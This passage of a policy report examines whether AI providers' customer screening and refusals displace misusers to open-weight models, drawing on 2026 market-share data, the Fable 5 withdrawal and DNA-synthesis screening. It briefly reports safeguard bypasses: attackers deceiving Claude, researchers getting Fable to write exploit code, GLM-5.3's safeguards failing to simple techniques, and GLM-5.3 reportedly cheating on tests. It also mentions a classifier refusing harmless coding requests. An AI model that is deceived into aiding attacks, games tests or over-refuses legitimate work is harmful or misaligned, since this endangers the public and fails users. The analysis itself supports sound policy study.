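In the previous section's example, which assumed no displacement, each check prevented $18 of harm on average and cost the provider, the applicants and the wrongly refused a total of $1.70. The check is still worth having for the public if less than about 91% of the harm moves to other providers. A provider with a 10% share saves $1.80 per check, so it may screen even if 95% of the harm moves elsewhere and each check prevents only 90 cents of harm at a cost of $1.70. A provider with a 2% share saves 36 cents and won't screen, even if only half the harm would move elsewhere and each check would prevent $9 of it.

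Displacement can also leave the public worse off than if the provider had accepted the misuser. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to investigate or close. A provider that monitors its customers well may sometimes prevent more harm by catching a misuser during an attack than by refusing them at sign-up, though few providers would knowingly accept an attacker.

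A wrongful refusal does less harm to legitimate customers if they can go elsewhere, as Hugging Face's investigators did when they turned to GLM-5.2. Restricting open-weight models to stop misusers from switching to them would also take that alternative away from defenders.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

The closest substitute for a leading closed model is often another closed model. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had equal scores on an index of cybersecurity ability from Epoch AI, a research group. But the companies selling both models screen customers, so a misuser who expects to fail their checks is more likely to choose an open-weight model. How much harm the misuser can still do depends partly on how capable that model is.

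Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A bank that avoids Chinese models therefore has a weaker substitute than a criminal who doesn't care where a model comes from.

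Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months. However, *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, which lowers their scores and could make the gap look larger than it is.

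The lag behind the best models is longer for someone who wants to run an open model privately. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the report's index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A misuser can use the strongest open models through a hosting company, but that company could read the requests.

Open models can be further behind closed models in hacking than they are overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open models overall, but its developer, Moonshot, deliberately weakened its hacking ability. The best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored it at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put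 the lag at six to seven months. Opus 5.5 and Astra had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores came from only a few tests.

Two earlier estimates were slightly lower. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. The four-month figure came from tests of individual skills, and the figure of nearly seven months came from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it was based on fewer simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

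AISI also warned that its findings didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon came close, scoring five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

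GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude's safeguards. They published the findings for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3 does little to stop misuse.

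### Which models do misusers choose?

Attackers are known to have used both closed and open-weight models. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose Claude, although it had to deceive the model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers misusing the company's own Gemini models. It also described Russian military hackers attacking Ukraine with malware that relied on the open-weight model Qwen. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had disclosed that malware in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described operations that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

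These cases can't show what fraction of misusers prefer each kind of model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly see misuse of their own products, so their reports contain many cases involving closed models. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, outsiders may never see its requests. Investigators might find traces of the model in an attack, as they did in Ukraine, but someone who uses a model only for planning may leave none.

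The cases do show that misusers sometimes choose a closed model when they could use an open one. The espionage group may have found Claude enough better than open models to justify the effort of deceiving it, or it may have found Claude easy to deceive. That campaign took place in 2025, when open models were weaker than they are now. Measuring displacement directly would require tracking where misusers go after a provider refuses them, and none of these reports does that.

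The release of GLM-5.3's weights might have provided indirect evidence. If refusals by closed providers had been holding back many capable attackers, attacks should have increased afterward. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release. He revisited the question in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in what people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

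Neither observation settles the matter. A month is a short time to plan an attack, and victims may not discover one until much later. The October disclosures don't show which models found the flaws or whether attackers found them first. Defenders were also using AI to search for flaws, so a rise in disclosures could partly mean that the defence was working.

### What a few months' lead can prevent

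One view is that refusing misusers has become futile, at least in cybersecurity. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers, and agreed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If even one company does so, customers refused elsewhere can use its model.

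Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a restriction on access can lose its effect. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to the model, in controlled environments. By late September, anyone could download it.

The opposing view is that a temporary restriction can prevent some harm permanently. Suppose a new closed model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and an equally capable open model will appear six months later. If defenders use the closed model to fix 60 of them first, attackers with the open model will find only 40. AISI calls the lag a window in which defenders can prepare. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

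After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore lose part of their lead if they distribute fixes slowly. Lambert notes, however, that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

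The extra effort of switching to an open model may stop some misusers even after that model has caught up with closed ones. Someone with little money or skill may be unable to rent the hardware or find a host that doesn't screen customers. A state-backed group can do both, though it may also have capable hackers who need the model less. Refusals by closed providers therefore probably deter amateurs more than professionals. Nobody has measured how many amateurs give up, and each cheap, unscreened hosting service makes it easier for them to continue.

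Uren's argument was stronger by September than when he wrote it, because an open model had since come close to Mythos Preview. But closed models had also moved further ahead, so refusing a misuser access to them still withheld help that GLM-5.3 couldn't provide. The value of a refusal therefore depends on the request. If a downloadable model would help the misuser equally well, nearly all the harm may be displaced, and the check inconveniences customers with little benefit to the public. A refusal can prevent much more harm when only the newest closed models can help, provided that defenders use the time before open models catch up.

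Closed models' lead over open models may give less protection when a misuser needs only a fixed level of ability. Software changes as people repair it, but the knowledge needed to grow a particular virus stays useful. Once an open model can supply that knowledge, it remains available however much closed models improve. Refusals before that point could still delay an attack and give governments time to prepare vaccines or better detection. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so even an open model that answers every question may leave most of the work undone.

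## Did customers switch when access was tightened in 2026?

In June 2026, US government intervention cut off legitimate customers' access to one leading American model and delayed their access to another. That summer is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on AI access, because an outside event changed customers' options regardless of their plans. Use of Chinese open-weight models surged in June, but those models were cheap, were improving quickly and had been gaining ground since the start of the year. The best-documented users of the withdrawn model mostly went back to an older model from the same company.

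### The withdrawal and the preview

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

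The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

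Anthropic couldn't serve any of Fable's customers for 19 days, partly because it knew too little about them. If its identity checks had already collected every customer's passport, it could presumably have kept serving the Americans.

Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", The Decoder reported. The limits applied to all three sizes of the model (Sol, Terra and Luna) and to versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI promised a wider release within weeks and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

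Neither event was much like the checks that providers normally run. A Fable customer couldn't regain access by showing a passport, and OpenAI limited its preview to a small group. Customers' reactions therefore show more about how they respond to losing access than about how much inconvenience they will put up with.

### Where Fable's users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to each proposed change to a program, crediting the Claude model that helped write it. Hua collected these lines from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Before the order, 82% of the group's credited changes named Fable. During the withdrawal, only 0.9% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still available.

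This method relies on changes that credit Claude, so it could miss people who left for another company. Such changes made up only about 7% of the group's proposed changes during the withdrawal, and Hua could not tell which tools, if any, had produced the rest. The figure had also been about 7% before Fable's release, though, and the developers kept proposing about five changes a day each, so there is no sign that many of them moved away from Claude. But people who try a new Claude model within three days are probably among Anthropic's keenest customers, so others may have been quicker to leave.

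After Fable returned, only 27% of the group's credited changes named it. One developer, whose credit line never named a model, accounted for more than a quarter of the changes in that period. Without those changes, Fable's share was about 37%, still less than half its earlier level. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5, and Fable came back with a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Some users may have stayed away because of the stricter screening, but Hua's data can't separate that from the other causes.

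Losing Fable made little measurable difference to the developers' work. Fable had scored 10.8 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, but the share of proposed changes that developers accepted within a week was only 1.4 points higher with Fable, which could easily be chance. This is a weak measure of productivity, since developers accepted over 90% of changes anyway and usually approved their own. Even so, the result suggests that a provider could restrict its best model without losing many ordinary customers if its second-best model is good enough for them. Those customers might be equally satisfied with a cheap open-weight model.

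### What happened on OpenRouter

The best public record of customers' choices across companies comes from the router OpenRouter. Dawn reported that the combined share of its traffic going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. According to Mint, customers used models from the top American and top Chinese labs about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. Starting from equal use, that growth would have given the Chinese models about 64% of the two groups' combined tokens in June.

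American models therefore lost share while their use was growing fast. Some customers may have left, but increased use by others more than offset the loss. Much of the change in share came from new work going to Chinese models rather than from existing customers leaving.

Several outlets measured the change differently. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives the Chinese share of all traffic, ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* counts only the ten most used models, and Journal du Net compares the two countries day by day. The table combines their figures with Mint's, so its rows are not strictly comparable.

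| Period | Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% of traffic on average |
| February 2026 | More than 30% of traffic each week from 8 February; 61% among the ten most used models late in the month |
| From about 19 March | More than American models almost every day |
| May | About equal to American models, counting only the top labs |
| June | About 64% of the top American and Chinese labs' combined use |
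| July | Nearly two thirds of traffic |

Chinese models extended their lead in the autumn. The weekly figures below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Each country's total appears to include only the nine or ten most used models, so dividing it by the overall total would understate both countries' shares.

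| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

Token counts also exaggerate how much work the Chinese models do. In September, about 90% of the tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash were cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed. Customers paid about 0.6 cents per million cache-read tokens.

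OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. Its figures leave out firms that buy directly, anyone who runs a model privately, and users of apps such as ChatGPT. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that its traffic came disproportionately from programming tools and apps that play fictional characters. People who choose a router can easily compare prices and change models, so they probably react more to a price difference than a bank with a long contract would.

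### Did the withdrawal cause the shift?

Chinese models overtook American models before the 12 June order. Yicai Global counted 7–13 September as their 20th straight week in the lead, so the first was the week ending 3 May. DeepSeek released its V4 model at the end of April, and Journal du Net credits that release with making DeepSeek the most used developer on OpenRouter from June. Journal du Net's daily comparison dates the Chinese lead from March.

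The order also removed little that OpenRouter's customers were using. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and GPT-5.6 had not yet come out. A mid-June ranking in Digital Today had three Claude models in the top ten, all older models that the order did not affect. Total traffic rose from 44.6 trillion tokens to 47.1 trillion in the week ending 15 June, though only the last three days of that week came after the order.

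The order could still have made customers worry about what they might lose next. Mint reported that it prompted many companies to examine how much they depended on individual labs and to try open-weight models. Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't switch it off. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called the episode a "shot across the bow". Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that building on one model makes a product less reliable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a provider can fix an ordinary outage but not a withdrawal required by law, and reports that France's president warned against building on models that might be "switched off overnight".

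American companies switched to Chinese models about as much as everyone else. Chinese models handled a record 58% of their OpenRouter tokens by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026), compared with just over 60% of all traffic on the platform. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites estimates of 60% and 63%, up from less than 10% a year earlier. If this worry had driven the change, foreign companies should have switched the most, since the order was aimed at foreign nationals. But this is only weak evidence that the worry wasn't the cause, because Anthropic's shutdown affected Americans too.

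The evidence from Fable's return is also ambiguous. American models didn't regain their share in July, perhaps because the withdrawal had never mattered much, or perhaps because companies that had spent June testing and adopting an open-weight model had little reason to switch back immediately.

Other changes in June could also explain the surge. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, and Digital Today noted that several American companies had moved away from flat-rate subscriptions. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai Global that companies' interest in Chinese open models accelerated from May to June, which fits either explanation. The withdrawal probably encouraged some companies to test alternatives sooner, but the shift had begun months before it.

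Large swings in market share had happened before without any change in access. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, mainly because closed models from xAI became popular. That drop of 20 percentage points is almost as large as the 22 points that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI lost in the first half of 2026.

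### The price gap

Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Claude Sonnet 5, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Some models use more tokens for the same task, so cost per task is a better comparison. On one set of tests reported by Mint, DeepSeek's best model cost $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 cost $0.95 and Fable cost $2.75. DeepSeek's model was less capable than Fable, but Kimi K3 was nearly as capable as Fable at about a third of the cost.

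Part of the gap exists because any cloud company can host an open-weight model and undercut the developer's price. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. At that price, a $3 identity check would take the host's revenue from nearly 17 million tokens. Anthropic could cover the same check with the revenue from 300,000 output tokens of Sonnet 5. A host competing on price has little money to spend on screening a small customer.

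Customers probably moved in 2026 more because models improved than because prices were low. As Chinese models became good enough for more kinds of work, more customers could take advantage of the discount. Low prices alone can't explain the move. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models already cost 87% to 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability in 2025, yet these models had only a quarter of the traffic that December.

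American models still led in spending. The Business Times reported that eight of the top ten models by tokens over a month in the summer were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. The higher prices of American models could explain the difference. By a rough calculation, if Chinese models handled 64% of tokens at GLM-5.2's price and American models handled the rest at Sonnet 5's, American companies would still collect 56% of the money. Providers pay for screening out of income, so losing a lot of low-priced traffic hurts them less than the token shares suggest.

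American companies responded by competing on price. At the end of July, OpenAI announced it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. Anthropic made the introductory price of Sonnet 5 permanent instead of raising it as planned. In the week of 7–13 September, Luna was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 18.2 trillion tokens. Luna has safeguards against dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests, so many customers evidently accepted a model with such checks when it was cheap enough. By early October, Chinese models held the top five places again.

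DeepSeek's traffic kept growing after it raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August. But the growth reported in October came from V4.1 Flash, one of the cheapest models available, so it doesn't show that customers had stopped caring about price.

### How readily do buyers change models?

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in the amount they buy when the price changes by 1%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. This comparison hides much of the effect of price, because expensive models are often better and people use them more for that reason.

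Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by tracking daily price changes among companies that host the same model. They estimated an elasticity just above one, so a host that cut its price by 10% would sell slightly more than 10% more tokens. They warn that they couldn't fully remove other influences on price. Switching between hosts of one model is easier than switching to a different model, which may require new instructions and testing. The elasticity between models could therefore well be lower in the short run.

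The same study found that customers switch less than the weekly rankings suggest. Half of the firms it observed on Microsoft's Azure used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those still used a single one for over 90% of their work. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its traffic came from older Sonnet models and little from other companies' models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* likewise reports that new models rarely draw their users from other developers. Fable's users also stayed with the same developer when they went back to the older Opus 4.8.

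*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that many users keep paying several times the price of an open-weight model, and infers that switching is expensive. They might also pay more because closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. The paper adds that some customers need a supplier they can hold responsible, which they don't get with a downloaded model. Banks and hospitals are obvious examples, and they are probably used to proving who they are. If so, the customers least likely to leave for an open-weight model may also be the ones who mind identity checks least.

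These estimates mostly come from 2025, when open-weight models were weaker. They also measure short-run reactions, and a company may need months to test a replacement. So even if the estimates are accurate, buyers could have become more willing to switch in 2026.

### Why companies said they switched

The companies that publicly explained their choice of a Chinese model mostly mentioned cost. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the change saved millions. In May, before the withdrawal, Airbnb's chief executive defended using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and called it "fast and cheap". Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that Harvey was pleased with the model's cost and its results on complex legal work. Harvey could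 also retrain the model for legal tasks.

None of the three is reported to have complained about screening, but this is weak evidence that screening played no part. Companies that talk to reporters about a switch may prefer to talk about savings, and a firm that failed an identity check has good reason not to mention it. Hugging Face is the clearest case of an organisation turning to an open-weight model because of refusals, and it did so during an emergency.

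The Business Times described a video creator in Chengdu who did change providers because of a check. Anthropic doesn't offer its services there, so he had been reaching Claude through a virtual private network and an intermediary. When Anthropic blocked his latest account, he moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, even though open-weight Chinese models were easily available to him. He still thought Claude was smarter at complex coding.

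### How to separate price, reliability and screening

OpenRouter's public totals can't show why anyone switched, because they don't follow individual customers. To find out, researchers would need records of the models each account used, the prices it paid, the requests a provider refused and any identity check it faced. OpenRouter may hold some of these records, and developers hold others. With them, researchers could study events that changed one factor and left the others mostly unchanged.

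Luna's price cut is a good test of whether price led customers to switch. Researchers could count how many accounts that had moved to Chinese models earlier in the year came back after the cut, and compare them with similar accounts that mainly used an American model whose price stayed the same. If most returned, price probably mattered more to them than the checks.

Comparing customers who faced different risks of losing access would help show whether concerns about reliability led them to switch. Foreign companies had more to fear from another order like the one in June than American companies did. If both groups had been switching at the same rate before 12 June and foreign companies switched faster afterwards, the difference would indicate how much the risk mattered. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June offers a smaller test, because some American organisations regained access while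 foreign partners were still waiting.

Researchers could use changes to Fable's safeguards to isolate the effect of wrongful refusals. If biologists used Fable more after Anthropic reduced its biology blocks in August, while historians didn't, refusals had probably been keeping the biologists away. Researchers could study privacy similarly by following banks and law firms after Anthropic relaxed its data-retention rule in September.

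An experiment would show most clearly whether identity checks make customers switch. A provider introducing a check in stages could randomly choose which customers face it first, then compare how many in each group cancel or reduce their spending. The provider could run this experiment alone, but it would need help from a router or the customers themselves to learn whether those who left went to an open-weight model, another closed provider or nowhere.

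## What happened to screening in DNA synthesis and cryptocurrency exchanges?

DNA synthesis companies and cryptocurrency exchanges faced this problem before AI providers did. In both markets, some sellers screened customers to prevent harm to outsiders while competitors offered much the same service without screening. The largest DNA companies have screened voluntarily since 2009 and kept most of the market, though many of their checks turned out to be weak. Binance, the largest exchange, let customers trade without proving their identity until regulators pressured it, and it remained the largest after adding checks.

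### DNA companies that screen by agreement

A laboratory can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that a reporter from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat this way in 2006. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common set of checks. They said they together held 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009).

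Members agreed to compare the full sequence of every gene ordered with a database of regulated pathogens, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. If any part matches, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. A DNA company usually has better evidence than an AI provider, because an order for a virus's genes shows exactly what the customer will receive, while a question about the virus may have many purposes.

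The consortium had 23 members by 2022. When a company joins, it must show that it can screen, but EBRC found that the consortium required no further test. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement largely an honour system. He writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a provider that skips it may win the order.

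Estimates of the consortium's market share have hardly changed since 2009. *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, a staff profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, again puts it at 80% and says about one order in five therefore goes unscreened. This inference is rough, since companies outside the consortium may screen and members may screen badly. But if the share is even roughly right, the companies that agreed to screen did not lose the market to those that didn't.

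Screening looks much rarer when companies are counted instead of sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many operate in countries whose governments have never asked them to screen, and researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Most companies that don't screen probably never took on the cost, and did not set out to attract customers by being lax.

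*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, points out that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. If somebody did, investigators might struggle to trace the material to its manufacturer. A DNA company pays the whole cost of a check, but it can therefore expect to bear very little of the harm that could result from skipping one.

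### The cost of a check as DNA became cheaper

Comparing a sequence with a database is now cheap, and free software can do it. Most of the cost of screening goes to checking whether a customer is legitimate, which can mean looking up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost of this check at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so human review would cost 7% to 20% of the price of a single order, and AI-assisted review less than 2%.

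These percentages rise as DNA gets cheaper. The materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Twist Bioscience's *Analyze your gene sequences for manufacturability* lists simpler genes of up to 1,800 bases (the "letters" of DNA) at 9 cents per base, so a 1,000-base gene costs $90. The $14.04 review is nearly 16% of that price, but would be under 2% of the price of a $900 gene. NTI warned that the fixed costs of screening were a growing burden and were straining the voluntary system.

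A flagged order can cost much more to screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that reviewing each one costs €100, which is more than Twist charges for a 1,000-base gene. RAND calls its cost estimates conservative and notes that some companies report $20 per customer. Most orders don't need such a review, but a company that sells mainly to virologists would face more of them than one that sells mainly to plant breeders.

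The burden of screening also depends on what a company makes. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that screening is a small part of operating costs for companies that specialise in long or difficult sequences. About four companies control much of the bulk market, where large-scale manufacturing gives them a bigger advantage than skipping checks would give a newcomer. Nearly all the companies and scientists they interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. A company may spend more on screening than its competitors without knowing whether the extra spending improves safety.

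### Did customers leave, and did the checks work?

The largest screening companies kept their customers partly because most legitimate buyers barely notice the check. A university biologist ordering a gene for a fluorescent protein, for example, doesn't have to prove much. But some scientists whose orders were flagged told Hovde and colleagues that they could not predict which sequences a company would question or what documents it would want, and that sorting this out delayed their work.

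Researchers also told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap, bulk orders to China. This fits the theory that customers move to sellers who screen less, but low prices alone could explain it. Some Chinese companies do screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) names BGI and Tsingke Biotech as consortium members. The interviews don't show how many buyers changed suppliers to avoid screening.

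Even less is known about misusers, because without a known attack to investigate, nobody can count the misusers refused by companies that screen and see where they went next. The best evidence on effectiveness comes from tests in which researchers place orders that a good check should stop. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 providers failed one such test, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. IFP says experts disputed the method, but unpublished studies also found the industry's screening inadequate.

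Companies therefore kept screening voluntarily despite competition, but their screening didn't necessarily stop determined misusers. Competition may be part of the reason. Customers can see a company's price and delivery date but not how carefully it checks other people's orders, and a consortium that never retests its members can't see that either. A company under pressure could save money by screening less thoroughly while still saying that it screens. Other explanations, including poor tools and unclear standards, are possible, and the test results can't distinguish between them.

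IFP argues that screening can work even if some sellers don't screen. In its model, a misuser chooses a seller, may be caught and reported, and may try again. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%, provided that the checks work and misusers can't tell which companies use them. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were.

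This result is more hopeful than the calculation in which one careless provider lets every misuser in. It depends on misusers being unsure which provider to try and having something to lose from a failed attempt. It is also based on a model, not on observed misusers, and IFP's authors work for Sentinel Bio, an organisation that funds DNA screening.

### Rules for DNA sellers at the end of 2026

The US government first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024, it began to use its buying power by requiring scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA from companies that screened (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The companies only had to declare that they screened, and later tests found that some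 that made the declaration screened poorly.

President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with software verified by a government standards agency, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will also test them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

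| Place | Position at the end of 2026 | Who has to comply | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November 2026, being phased in | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want their business | Full force in October 2027; bills in Congress would cover other suppliers |
| Britain | Government guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | The government has called mandatory screening a priority |
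| European Union | No legal duty to screen | Nobody | A proposed Biotech Act would require screening, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027 |

Conditions on funding have changed some companies' behaviour, even abroad. IFP spoke to a German provider that began using a premium screening tool because its customers needed a screened supplier to qualify for American research grants. In this case, screening helped the company win business. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so a foreign company that can't sell to them loses access to a large part of the market.

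A supplier with only private customers has no such incentive. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that Senate bill S. 3741 would close this gap by having the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers.

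Certifying suppliers may also make it easier for misusers to find uncertified ones. Funded scientists need to know which suppliers are certified, but misusers could use any public list to rule those suppliers out. IFP warned against such lists for this reason. A law that covered every supplier would avoid the problem, because misusers would have to assume that any supplier might screen.

Many of the companies that would have to obey such a law want it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A DNA company that already screens has a commercial reason to support a mandate, which would impose the same cost on its competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could benefit at the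 expense of small ones. Hovde and colleagues consider this unlikely because screening tools are cheap and the industry has many specialised competitors.

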